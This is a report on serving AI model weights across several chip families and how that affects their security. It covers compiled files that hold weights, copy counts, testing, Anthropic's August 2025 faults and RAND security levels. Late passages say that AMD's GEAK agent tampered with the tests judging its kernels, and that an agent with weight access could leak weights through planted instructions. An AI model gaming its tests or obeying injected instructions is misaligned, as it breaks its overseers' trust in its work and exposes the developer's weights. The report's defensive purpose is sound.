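*Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two competing 4-bit formats. Both store each weight as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 or one of their negatives, and multiply each small group of weights by a common scale. MXFP4, an industry standard around which AMD built its 4-bit software, uses groups of 32 weights and requires the scale to be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses groups of 16 and allows finer scales.

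Suppose the largest weight in a group is 7. With MXFP4, engineers must choose between a scale of 1, which cuts this weight to 6, and a scale of 2, which doubles every rounding step. With NVFP4, they can choose a scale of 1.125, which stores the 7 as 6.75 and loses less precision on the smaller weights than a scale of 2 would. The finer scales take up more space. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill about 1,490 gigabytes in MXFP4 and 1,575 in NVFP4.

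AMD's MI355X, which Anthropic already uses, supports only one 4-bit format, MXFP4, while the newer MI455X also supports NVFP4. A developer with an NVFP4 copy of the weights for its Nvidia GPUs may therefore be able to reuse it on the MI455X, but needs another copy for the MI355X. Amazon's *NxD Inference Features Configuration Guide* lists one 8-bit integer format and two 8-bit floating-point formats for Trainium. Amazon's software saves the rounded weights as a new checkpoint.

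A rounded copy is slightly less accurate than the master checkpoint. But paying customers get their answers from the rounded copy, so a thief would lose little by stealing it instead of the master.

#### Splitting and rearranging the weights

Next, engineers divide the weights among the chips in a way that depends on the chips' memory and network. In an example for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, AWS estimates that the model needs 148 gigabytes of memory. AWS therefore uses 16 cores of the first Trainium generation, with 16 gigabytes each. On Trainium2, each core available to the software has 24 gigabytes, so eight would be enough. The developer would then have to divide the weights into eight larger pieces and couldn't reuse the 16 old ones as they are.

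Engineers also join or transpose tables so that the chip can read them in fewer, larger portions. For example, they often merge three tables from the attention step, where the model relates tokens to each other. These changes destroy no information, so anyone who has all the pieces and knows the layout can undo them with a short script.

An operator can split the weights among the chips in advance or while the model is loading. AWS's NxD Inference library by default saves the split weights when it compiles the model, which leaves another complete copy on disk. The newer software described in AWS's *How to onboard a model to vLLM Neuron* can read the original checkpoint during loading and load only the part each chip needs. If the model is a mixture of experts, each chip can load just its own experts.

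#### Writing kernels and compiling

Engineers also have to write the model's calculations in a form the toolchain can use. To run a new kind of model on Trainium through vLLM, they write its configuration, its code and instructions for loading its weights. AWS supplies kernels for common operations such as attention, but an unusual model may need new ones.

The Trainium toolchain then runs the code once on sample inputs and records the operations in an intermediate language called HLO. A compiler turns this into a NEFF, Amazon's file format for compiled programs. Similarly, for TPUs, JAX records the operations and XLA compiles them. On Nvidia GPUs, developers can use TensorRT. Nvidia's *How TensorRT Works* explains that the software tries the available kernels on the target GPU and picks the fastest for each layer. TensorRT then writes a file called an engine. For AMD GPUs, the ROCm compiler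 turns kernels into code objects, binary files for one chip architecture.

On Nvidia and AMD GPUs, developers can also skip the engine and have vLLM or SGLang call the kernels directly. These frameworks then load the weights from a checkpoint, and there is no large compiled file.

Programs for Trainium accept only inputs of fixed sizes, so AWS's software compiles several versions of each program and pads each input to the next larger size. With automatic settings, the sizes are the powers of two from 128 tokens up to the longest permitted input, so a limit of 131,072 tokens gives 11 sizes. Processing the prompt and generating the reply each need a separate set of versions, so one model on one arrangement of chips needs 22 compiled versions.

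Mistakes in this step can be hard to notice. AWS warns that if engineers choose the wrong convention for encoding token positions, the model runs without errors but produces garbage. In 2025, a fault in the XLA compiler made some of Claude's answers worse without stopping the service.

#### Storing and loading

All chip families can use the same storage, encryption and distribution network for the files. Each family needs different software to load the weights into the accelerators' memory, and a wrong setting can leave weights where the developer does not expect them. For example, if a developer compiles a model for Trainium with its weights in a separate file, the runtime loads the program onto the chip but not the weights. According to AWS's *PyTorch NeuronX Tracing API for Inference*, the application has to move the weights with an extra command. Otherwise they stay in the host's memory,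 and the host copies them to the chip for every request.

| Step | Common to all families | Redone for a new family |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Trained weights, accuracy targets | Rounding, unless the formats match |
| Splitting | The model's layers and table sizes | Number, size and layout of the pieces |
| Program | The mathematical description of the model | Kernels, compilation, often some model code |
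| Storage | Storage service, encryption, transfer | Usually nothing |
| Loading | The checkpoint, if it is in a common format | Loading code, runtime, driver |

### Which files contain the weights

According to Nvidia's documentation, an ordinary TensorRT engine file contains "almost all the weights", which is why its size is close to the memory the weights will need. A thief who copied the file could run the model on a suitable GPU. Nvidia also warns in its *Cybersecurity Disclosures* for TensorRT-RTX, a related product, that someone may be able to reconstruct the original model from an engine file. Encrypting the original model doesn't protect the engine, which is a separate file.

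Developers can instead build a weight-stripped engine. Nvidia's *Refitting an Engine* explains that TensorRT then leaves out the weights it does not need for optimizing the program, though a few constants may remain. When the application starts, it restores the missing weights from the original model, which Nvidia calls refitting. The option is meant to avoid storing the same weights twice and was not designed as a security measure. Nvidia's instructions end by saving the complete engine for future use, which writes a new file containing the weights to the server's disk.

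Amazon's tools differ in where they store the weights. The tracing function in Amazon's PyTorch software puts them inside the NEFF unless the developer turns this off. NxD Inference saves the split weights beside the program. The NEFFs in AWS's *NeuronWorkshop2025*, a public collection for a Llama-type model, are 1.5 to 1.75 megabytes each. At two bytes per weight, the largest could hold fewer than 900,000 weights, while the smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models has about a billion.

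Whether an XLA program contains weights depends on how the engineer writes the JAX code. Weights passed to the function as inputs stay outside the program, but if the function refers to weights defined elsewhere in the code, JAX treats them as constants and by default builds them into the program. JAX's *Handling of closed-over constants* describes a newer method that keeps large constants out of the compiled program, but as of April 2026 developers still had to turn it on. Even with this method, JAX builds the constants in when a developer exports a program for use elsewhere.

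Engineers often include weights in a program as constants by accident. JAX's *Warn on excessive captured constants*, which explains a change to the software, calls this one of the most common reasons that programs are slow to prepare. JAX now warns when the constants exceed two gigabytes. XLA cannot cache a program larger than that, so one cached program could hold the weights of a small model or part of a large one, but not all the weights of a large model.

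Building weights into the program also appears to have no speed advantage. coronagraphoto's *Performance*, from a small astronomy project that uses JAX, compares the two methods with 4.46 gigabytes of data on one GPU. Compilation took 43.7 seconds with the data built in and 5.6 seconds with the data as an input. Once compiled, both versions took about 23 milliseconds per run. A language model might behave differently, but a developer probably loses little by keeping weights out of its XLA programs.

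ROCm code objects normally contain only kernels. A matrix multiplication kernel receives the memory address of the weights when it runs, so the same kernel works for many models. AMD's public kernel library, AITER, already includes a code object for NVFP4 multiplication on the MI455X.

| File | Does it contain the weights? | What can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TensorRT engine | Yes, almost all | Building a weight-stripped engine |
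| Weight-stripped TensorRT engine | No, except for some constants | Saving it again after refitting |
| NEFF from AWS's tracing function | Yes, by default | A setting that separates them |
| NEFF from NxD Inference | No, but the split weights lie beside it | Turning off the saving of split weights |
| XLA program | Only if the code treats them as constants | Passing them as inputs |
| ROCm code object | Normally no | An engineer deliberately building them in |

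#### What a program without weights reveals

A compiled program without weights can still reveal trade secrets. Someone who examines it may learn the number of layers, the sizes of the tables, the number format and how the developer splits the model among chips. A competitor could use these details to design its own model but would still have to train it, which is the expensive part, so losing the program is much less serious than losing the weights.

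Some files contain a small part of the main model's weights. To speed up generation, developers can use a small draft model to guess the next tokens, which the main model then checks. AWS supports one such method, EAGLE, and requires the draft model's file to include the main model's output layer. In the Llama model with 70 billion weights, this layer has about a billion, or 1.5% of the total. Nobody can run the main model with this layer alone, but the developer should still treat the file as secret.

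Compilers also save intermediate files for debugging, and if the weights are constants in the program, these files may contain them too. A developer can catch many such accidents by checking file sizes. TensorRT can report how many bytes of weights an engine uses and how many are missing from the file, so an automatic check could reject engines that are not stripped.

### How many copies of the weights

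Suppose a developer serves three models in two number formats on four chip families. It uses two generations of each family and three arrangements of chips per generation, such as 8, 16 and 64 chips per copy of the model. If every combination gets its own compiled program with weights inside, or its own set of split weights, there are 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 144 complete sets of files containing a model's weights. The three master checkpoints bring the total to 147.

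The number falls sharply if the developer keeps the weights separate from the programs and splits them only during loading. The developer then needs the master checkpoints and one rounded copy for each model and number format. That makes 24 rounded copies if each family needs its own rounding, or six if all families can use the same ones.

| How the developer stores the weights | One chip family | Four chip families |
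|---|---|---|
| Inside programs, or split in advance | 39 | 147 |
| Separate, with rounded copies for each family | 9 | 27 |
| Separate, with rounded copies that all families share | 9 | 9 |
| Master checkpoints only, with rounding during loading | 3 | 3 |

In this example, adding three chip families creates 108 more sets of files containing the weights if the developer is careless, and 0 to 18 if it is careful. The real numbers would differ, because not every model runs in every format on every chip, and two generations of one family may need different formats, as AMD's do.

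Storing only the master checkpoints means the fewest stored copies of the weights, but it isn't necessarily best. For a model as large as Kimi K3, each group of machines would have to read 5,600 gigabytes of 16-bit weights at startup, instead of about 1,500. All the serving machines would also need access to the most accurate copy. A developer would usually do better to round the weights once, store them in a layout that all its loading software can read, and keep the master checkpoints away from the serving fleets.

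The developer still needs all 144 programs, and more on Trainium because of the fixed input sizes. It has to rebuild some of them whenever it changes the compiler, but may not have to for a new version of the model with the same layers and sizes. AWS's *PyTorch Neuron (torch-neuronx) Weight Replacement API for Inference* shows how to compile a program with one network's weights and then run it with another's. TensorRT also allows new weights if the developer enables this when building the engine. By default, however, a weight-stripped engine must be refilled with the same weights it was built with, so a new version of the model needs a new engine.

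The count also leaves out the copies in the accelerators' memory. Each group of serving machines holds one, regardless of how the developer organizes its files. Stealing 100 files from one storage account may be no harder or easier than stealing ten, since a thief who takes over the account gets them all. Extra copies matter most when they end up somewhere with weaker protection, such as a compiler's cache or an engineer's test machine.

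### The software a developer has to trust

Compiled programs that don't contain the weights need less secrecy, but the developer still has to trust them because they run on machines that hold the weights. An attacker who can change a program may be able to make it copy the weights. Nvidia compares loading a TensorRT engine from an untrusted source to running untrusted code on both the GPU and the host, with no barrier to contain it. It recommends building engines on a trusted machine and signing them before sending them to the serving machines, which can then detect changes.

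Each new chip family brings its own versions of the following software:

| Chip family | Compiler | Runtime and driver | Communication between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | CUDA compiler, TensorRT builder | CUDA and TensorRT runtimes, Nvidia driver | NCCL |
| TPUs | XLA | TPU runtime and driver | Operations that XLA builds into the program |
| Trainium | Neuron compiler | Neuron runtime and driver | Operations in the Neuron runtime |
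| AMD GPUs | ROCm compiler | ROCm runtime, AMD driver | RCCL, MoRI |

The runtime and the driver handle the weights in usable form, so a developer has to trust them completely. The collective-communication libraries in the last column combine the partial results from the chips that share a model. They normally carry results rather than weights, but they run in the same processes and can often read and write the accelerators' memory. Some, such as AMD's MoRI, use RDMA, which lets one machine access another's memory without involving its processor in every transfer.

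Compilers and conversion tools run before the service starts, often on other machines. During an ordinary TensorRT build, the build server holds at least two copies of the weights in memory, one from the original model and one for the new engine, so the developer has to guard it as carefully as the servers that answer users. The developer can instead build an engine with empty placeholders for most of the weights and add the real ones later. For Trainium, the developer could compile with random weights of the right size and replace them on the serving machine. AWS lets developers compile on ordinary cloud servers, so the build server needs neither the real weights nor Trainium chips.

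This separation can make the model run somewhat slower. When the constants in a formula are fixed, TensorRT can combine several operations in one kernel. If the developer marks all of them as replaceable, TensorRT has to keep some operations separate. Developers can avoid most of the slowdown by marking only the large tables of weights, which are also the ones a thief wants.

The tools that round the weights do need access to them. In its *Security Considerations* for Model Optimizer, one of these tools, Nvidia warns that the tool can run an attacker's code if it loads a malicious model file unsafely. Python's older "pickle" format has this problem. AWS's inference library still accepts pickle checkpoints, although AWS recommends the newer safetensors format because it loads faster and needs less memory. Safetensors is also safer because its files hold only data.

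Developers usually package the serving software in container images, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs. An image for TPUs is of little use on Trainium, so the developer maintains several, each with its own libraries to update. Published security flaws in GPU drivers and container software show that such updates are necessary.

Compiling takes time, so toolchains save finished programs in caches and reuse them. These caches are easier to overlook. DJL's *Transformers-NeuronX Engine in LMI*, the manual for an older serving package for Amazon's chips, describes settings that let an operator choose a storage location from which servers fetch compiled programs. Anyone who can write to that location may be able to replace a program. AWS also runs *optimum-neuron-cache*, a public cache of compiled files for popular open models, with separate folders for the first two Trainium generations.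 The public cache saves hobbyists time, but the developer of a secret model should compile its own programs and let only its build servers write to its cache.

### Open and closed toolchains

The toolchains also differ in how much of their source code developers can read. AMD publishes its compiler and most of its kernels. Nvidia publishes some of its libraries but keeps much of CUDA and TensorRT closed. Google and Amazon are in between, with open frameworks and libraries on top of partly closed compilers and runtimes.

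Shan and colleagues think AMD's openness gives it an advantage now that AI agents write much of the code, since an agent can read the compiler and kernels when something fails. They cite Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, who used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal serving software running on AMD hardware. That anecdote is about a first working version and doesn't show how long it took to make the software fast and reliable. SemiAnalysis isn't a neutral observer, because it reports more ROCm bugs than anyone else and has contributed fixes.

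Open code also has a security advantage, because a developer can inspect it, remove parts it doesn't need and build the rest on its own servers, so it doesn't have to trust binaries from the chip designer. With closed software, the developer has to rely on the designer's tests and signatures. Attackers can read open code too, but they can also study closed binaries, and a large developer has more reason than most to pay for a thorough review.

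Such a review is useful only if the developer can keep up with the changes. In a few months of 2026, two of AMD's kernel libraries received well over a hundred proposed changes for the MI455X alone, and about a quarter of them were closed without being adopted. Some files in an open library are also precompiled, like the code object for NVFP4 multiplication, so a developer cannot review them by reading the surrounding source code. ROCm's openness could therefore reduce the trust needed, but only for developers that check and build it themselves.

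### What portable software can and cannot unify

PyTorch, JAX, Triton and vLLM are meant to reduce the work of adding each chip family, at different levels of the software. PyTorch and JAX let engineers describe a model's calculations without naming the chip. Triton is a language for writing kernels that can run on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. vLLM provides a common interface, so users and the developer's other software can send requests the same way whichever chip processes them.

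Much of the software beneath this common layer is still specific to the chip. With AWS's vLLM software, engineers can write the model code in PyTorch, but the functions that matter most for speed call Trainium kernels. These functions also have a version for ordinary processors, which the compiler uses while recording the operations. AMD's version of vLLM has seven implementations of attention. The best one depends on the model and the chip, so a developer still has to choose and tune.

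Software support can also lag behind new chips. In July 2026, PyTorch's code for the MI455X depended on an unreleased version of ROCm and lacked several of the most valuable kernels. The MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD needs different kernels for the two. The instruction sets of Nvidia's Rubin and Blackwell chips, however, are very similar. Nvidia's *Advanced Topics* lists compatibility settings that let one TensorRT engine run on several types of GPU. A second generation from the same designer can therefore add a little work or almost as much as a new family.

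The available measurements suggest that getting a model to run is a small part of the job, because working software can still leave most of the hardware's capacity unused. Shan and colleagues report that less than 30 days of fixes to AITER and vLLM made the model Kimi K2.5 respond up to 18 times faster on AMD GPUs. The vLLM project measured gains of 1.2 to 4.4 times from its latest work on AMD GPUs.

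AI agents now do some of this tuning. AMD's agent GEAK rewrote one type of kernel for the MI355X and made the whole service about 22% faster. For another type, which mixture-of-experts models need, its gains stalled at about 10%. A 22% gain can decide whether a chip is worth using. In the invented price comparison, chip B cost $0.81 per million tokens and chip A cost $0.73. With 22% more speed, chip B would cost about $0.66.

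These figures come from AMD's own notes and from software that already ran on AMD GPUs. They don't measure the work of moving a kernel from Nvidia to AMD, let alone to a TPU or Trainium chip, which are built quite differently from GPUs. They are also easy to get wrong. AMD had to stop GEAK from changing the tests that judged its kernels, and another AMD tool checks for programs that only print "PASS". A developer should be at least as suspicious of machine-written kernels that will run next to its weights.

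Sharing more software between chip families gives a developer less to review, but it also makes some flaws more dangerous. Nvidia's library NIXL, which moves the intermediate results of a conversation between machines, has accepted contributions for Trainium and, since June 2026, for AMD GPUs. AMD previously maintained its own copy. If a developer uses NIXL on all three families, an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to exploit that flaw on any of them until it is repaired, though one repair fixes all three stacks.

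## The people and testing each chip family needs

Once a model runs on a new chip family, engineers have to keep writing kernels, find compiler faults, plan capacity, respond to alarms, check that the model behaves as it does on other chips, and work with the chip's designer. Some of these engineers need access to machines that hold the real weights, and a thief could take over any account with that access.

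### The recurring work

Job advertisements are the best public evidence of how a developer divides this work. In *Staff+ Software Engineer, Inference Runtime*, Anthropic seeks a technical lead for the core serving software that all its chips share. Separate accelerator teams build on this core. The lead is supposed to ensure that each new model or chip needs only its own specialized code, but Anthropic says the complexity of its development environment "grows with every platform we add".

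Anthropic advertises separately for TPU and GPU specialists. Its *TPU Kernel Engineer* adapts models to low-precision arithmetic, designs the communication between chips and debugs kernels in assembly language, the human-readable form of machine code. Its GPU performance engineers work on everything from custom kernels to distributed systems. Another team runs Claude on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and handles routing, capacity and daily operations there. Anthropic's *Staff + Sr. Software Engineer, Cloud Inference* advertisement mentions that the providers' hardware and networks differ, so a new cloud probably means more work even if Anthropic already knows the chips.

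Anthropic does not publish the size of these teams. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, told investors in November 2026 that getting a model to run on new chips used to take dozens of engineers six to 12 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*. Thirty engineers working for nine months would be 22.5 person-years of work.

In Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon's big AI investment*, Brown had earlier called designing for more than one chip "a huge cost" and said most of it came at the start. But the advertisements suggest that much of the work continues after that. Anthropic has a reason to stress the difficulty, because it presents its mix of chips as an advantage that competitors would struggle to copy.

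Some tasks bring people closer to the weights than others. No company has disclosed its practice, so the last column below describes what a careful developer could arrange.

| Work | What a new chip family adds | Need for the real weights |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel writing | Nearly all the work | Low; random weights of the right size are enough for most tests |
| Compiler debugging | Nearly all the work | Occasional, when a fault appears only in the live service |
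| Capacity planning | Another forecast and another reserve of spare machines | None |
| On-call response | People who know the chips, available day and night | Frequent, if engineers log in to failing machines |
| Equivalence testing | Another full set of tests | The tests need the weights, but engineers need only the results |
| Liaison with the vendor | Another company's engineers | None in normal cases |

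On-call work probably adds the most people with access. If engineers are on call one week in six, each chip family needs at least six people who can reach its machines in an emergency. Four families then need at least 24 people, unless some engineers know several kinds of chip.

### Equivalence testing

A developer that promises equally good answers from all its chips has to test whether the model behaves the same way on each. The answers can't be identical word for word, because chips round their results and add numbers in different orders. The resulting differences in the last digits are tiny, but they can change which token the software draws. Engineers therefore have to decide how much difference is harmless. Anthropic calls its equivalence standards strict but has not published them.

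Engineers can test a single kernel by comparing its results with those of a slower, trusted version on an ordinary processor. They test the complete model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Anthropic then gives a new version to a small "canary" group before everyone gets it. Anthropic also lists shadow traffic and rollback in the runtime advertisement. Shadow traffic means sending copies of real requests to the new version while users see only the old version's answers. Rollback means returning to the old version if something goes wrong.

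Small faults can pass all these tests. If a model answers 90% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, chance typically moves its score by about one percentage point. A fault that ruins 0.8% of the answers lowers the score by at most 0.8 points, so engineers can't tell the drop from random variation.

Some faults also appear only when a server handles a particular number of requests at once. Shan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, on AMD GPUs with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one set-up, the model scored about 94% at every load except 64 simultaneous requests, where it scored about 80%. A worse version of the fault had produced fluent but wrong answers and a score of zero. AMD traced that version to a kernel that used memory before setting its contents, and fixed it in June 2026. It attributed the remaining drop to rare numerical cases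 in its quantization kernels and declined to prioritize a fix. A large developer might have to fix such a fault itself.

The number of necessary tests grows with the number of chip families. The earlier example had three models in two number formats, with two chip generations per family and three arrangements of chips. In that example, a change to shared code affects 36 combinations on one chip family and 144 on four, and the developer has to test each combination at several loads.

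### The faults of August 2025

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem, the most detailed public account of this problem, describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse. None was a security breach, so the postmortem is evidence about the burden of testing, not about theft. In the table below, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are the small, medium and large versions of Claude.

| Fault | Introduced | Affected requests | Fixed | Specific to a chip family? |
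|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 to 18 September | No |
| TPU misconfiguration | 25 August | Some to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; share not public | 2 September | Yes |
| XLA compiler fault | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Some to Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; share not public | From 4 September | Yes |

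#### The routing error

On 5 August, Anthropic's software began sending some ordinary requests to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. The share was small until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The worst hour was on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

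The error was much rarer on other companies' platforms. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. A developer with only Nvidia GPUs could make the same mistake if it had separate servers for short and long inputs.

#### The TPU misconfiguration

The second fault came from an optimization meant to speed up the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected only Anthropic's own service, not Bedrock or Vertex AI. Anthropic reversed the change after eight days and added a test for unexpected characters.

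#### The compiler fault

The third fault traces back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token. This happened at a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround before they understood the cause.

The cause was a mismatch between two number formats. Anthropic's models calculate next-token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. The part of the TPU that processes these numbers works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format with about seven digits. By default, the XLA compiler may run some operations in fp32 because that is faster, so operations that had to agree on the most probable token were using values of different precision.

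In a simplified example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4005, which bf16 rounds to about 0.4004. One operation uses the fp32 value to set the cut-off for acceptable tokens at 0.4005. Another compares the bf16 value with this cut-off and discards the most probable token because 0.4004 is too low.

Anthropic's engineers identified the mismatch in August 2025, rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the old workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most probable tokens quickly by allowing mistakes among the least probable ones, which rarely matter. On TPUs, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together.

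The fault was hard to study because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. It then switched to an exact top-k operation, which was only slightly slower, and standardized some other operations on fp32.

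#### How much the extra chips were to blame

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single wrong token. Each fault also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause.

Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether the flexibility justified the loss in development speed and customer experience, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*. He works for a competitor, but two of the three faults support his point. The programmer Mike Hearn saw no sign of unit tests, which automatically check one small part of a program, and thought Anthropic's plans relied too heavily on more evaluations of the whole model.

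If Hearn is right, better testing would have caught some of these problems without a change of chips. A developer that served Claude only on Nvidia GPUs would have avoided these two faults but might have run into others in Nvidia's software. The episode shows that a workaround can hide such a fault for months, even at a developer with unusually skilled engineers, but one episode at one company can't show how often an extra chip family causes trouble.

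### Access during debugging

Debugging can give more people access to the weights. If a fault disappears when an engineer turns on the debugging tools or moves the program to a test machine, the engineer will want to examine the servers where it occurs, which hold the complete model. A developer may then give access to those servers to people who don't normally need it, such as a compiler specialist.

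Anthropic limited when its engineers could read users' conversations, especially ones that users had not reported, and acknowledged that this made the faults harder to find. These limits protected users' privacy, not the weights, but strict controls on the weights could easily cause similar delays. While customers are getting bad answers, managers have a strong reason to grant exceptions, and someone has to remember to withdraw them afterwards.

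Anthropic promised better tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing their privacy, and did not announce any loosening of its controls. This suggests that a developer can respond to this pressure without giving more people access. But such tools take time to build, and a new chip family brings new faults before the developer has the tools to investigate them.

### Engineers at the chip designers

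Chip designers also help find faults in their own hardware and compilers. Anthropic sent a reproducer, a short program that triggers a fault, to the engineers who had developed the approximate top-k algorithm. It gave correct results on an ordinary processor but wrong ones on a TPU. Such a program needs no real weights, but an engineer in a hurry might instead send the compiler's debugging files, which can contain weights. A developer should therefore check every reproducer before it leaves the company, even when the repair is urgent.

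Vendors are often involved well before anything breaks. Amazon's job posting *Sr. ML Kernel Performance Engineer, AWS Neuron, Annapurna Labs* is for a team that writes fast Trainium kernels for customers' workloads. AMD is working with OpenAI to optimize "GPT-class workloads" on the MI455X. To do this well, vendor engineers may need to know the sizes of a model's tables and how the model uses the chip, but they don't need the trained weights.

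A developer needs less help if the vendor explains how its chips work. Semafor reports that Amazon agreed to open up Trainium's instruction set, the list of basic commands the chip can carry out. Brown called this a key benefit of Trainium2. Nvidia tries to hide the same information, so Anthropic hired engineers who could work it out from the chips. Anthropic's staff could also find faults in Amazon's software without Amazon's help. When Anthropic was young, Amazon lent it a first-generation Trainium chip, and an employee found a flaw in the compiler within a weekend.

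Where vendor engineers work may matter too. Shan and colleagues write that most of AMD's best engineers are in Shanghai and that China-based teams build many of the most important parts of ROCm. Nothing suggests that these engineers have misused customers' information, but a developer that fears theft by the Chinese state would want to know who can open its bug reports and where those people are.

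#### The AMD repository

A senior director at AMD kept a configuration file in a public code repository on GitHub. The file listed Anthropic as a "customer" and gave it 30 priority points, the maximum and the same as Meta. SemiAnalysis reported this on 19 July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. Three days later, AMD and Anthropic announced their agreement and confirmed for the first time that Anthropic was already using AMD GPUs.

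The file contained no weights, and the early news probably did Anthropic little harm. But a supplier's employee did reveal a developer's confidential business relationship, apparently by accident, and Anthropic could not have prevented it with access controls on its own systems. A supplier that holds sensitive details about a model's design could expose them in the same way, but it can't expose weights it never received.

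### AI-written kernels

AI models now write many of the kernels that used to require specialists. AMD and Anthropic plan to extend this through a multiyear collaboration agreed in July 2026. AMD says Claude will optimize workloads for Instinct GPUs and speed up ROCm development, and that its own engineering and product teams will use Claude widely.

AI models have improved quickly at this work. In August 2025, AMD's agent GEAK produced correct versions of 19 out of 30 expert-written kernels, and its versions ran at 0.92 times the speed of the originals on average, according to Tom's Hardware. By July 2026, GEAK had sped up a complete service by 22%, and AMD's head of AI, Vamsi Boppana, claimed that some machine-written kernels beat the best hand-tuned ones.

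In a video for investors in November 2026, Anthropic made the larger claim that its model Claude Mythos Preview got Claude running on AMD's MI355X in three days, with "basically no human intervention", and wrote or ported almost all the kernels. If the old estimate of six to 12 months is right, that is at least 60 times faster. According to a footnote, the three days covered only the processing of prompts, for one model, at "a useful level of performance". Anthropic did not say whether the work included generating replies, or how fast the model ran compared with Nvidia GPUs.

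The old estimate is also based on Anthropic's experience with other chips rather than on a second team doing the same job by hand. In its prospectus, the company says only that it can add new chips "in a fraction of the time it once took", without giving a number. The claim is still more informative than most because Anthropic buys these chips rather than selling them. A better test will come in 2027, when Anthropic receives its first MI450 chips, which need different kernels from the MI355X.

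OpenAI has had a similar experience. Philippe Tillet, who works on kernels there, said in July 2026 that a single engineer had confirmed within a few days that everything worked on AMD's new Helios racks. He added that agents were "taking over our jobs, in a sense, as kernel engineers". But Anthropic (2026) was still advertising that month for human engineers to write TPU kernels.

#### Fewer people, more agents

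AI-written kernels should reduce the number of people who need access to each stack, including people at the vendor. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, recalled checking if AMD staff were supporting Anthropic's MI355X engineer, who turned out to need no help. If a developer's own agents can find and repair a fault in open software such as ROCm, the developer also has less reason to send the vendor code that reproduces it.

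But agents need their own access to real chips, because they have to run a kernel, often many times, to learn whether it is correct and fast. Shan and colleagues give their agents direct access to the machines. The agents start tests, read the errors and try again, either alone or after consulting a person. One engineer can have dozens of agents running, each of which needs GPUs. SemiAnalysis works with openly available models, so its agents have no secret weights to expose. It is unclear from the public accounts whether Claude could read the real weights when it got Anthropic's software running on AMD GPUs over a weekend.

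Suppose a chip family once needed 30 engineers, ten of whom could log in to machines with the real weights. Now five engineers do the same work, each with 12 AI agents, and all five have access. If the agents inherit their engineers' permissions, 65 people and agents can reach the weights instead of ten, but the number falls to five if the agents get only machines with random weights.

An agent with access to the weights could expose them by mistake, or because an attacker has planted instructions in a web page or code library that it reads. It may also take unintended shortcuts, as AMD learned when GEAK tampered with its own tests. With agents writing kernels, fewer engineers would be checking much more code. The developer can keep agents away from the weights while they write and tune a kernel, and let a separate automatic test run the real model and return only a score. Someone the developer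 trusts still has to review each kernel before it goes into service.

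## Protecting the weights on each chip family

The strength of protection needed depends on who might try to steal the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attackers it should stop. Its researchers studied real attacks and interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

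### The standard to meet

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Storage only on servers, keys in a key management system, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Central storage, access only through interfaces that make copying difficult |
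| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outbound data |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, formally verified hardware |

Each RAND security level includes the measures of the levels below it. From SL2 upwards, RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems, because many other protections depend on this. It also warns that a thief can still get the weights from an otherwise well-protected developer if a less secure copy exists.

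A developer with four chip families can follow this advice for its stored files by keeping them in one closely guarded store that supplies every fleet. It has less choice about the copies in the accelerators' memory, which have to be wherever the chips are. If three of its fleets meet SL4 and the fourth meets only SL2, a criminal group that could not break into the first three may still steal the weights from the fourth.

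RAND's experts disagreed most about the top two security levels, SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement. In mid-2024, RAND considered confidential computing not yet ready for production and SL5 impossible to achieve.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since begun to turn the top level into detailed requirements. Security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it. The standard aims to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It advises them to approach chip designers early, because new hardware protections take years to develop. A developer with four chip families would have to persuade four designers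 to add these protections.

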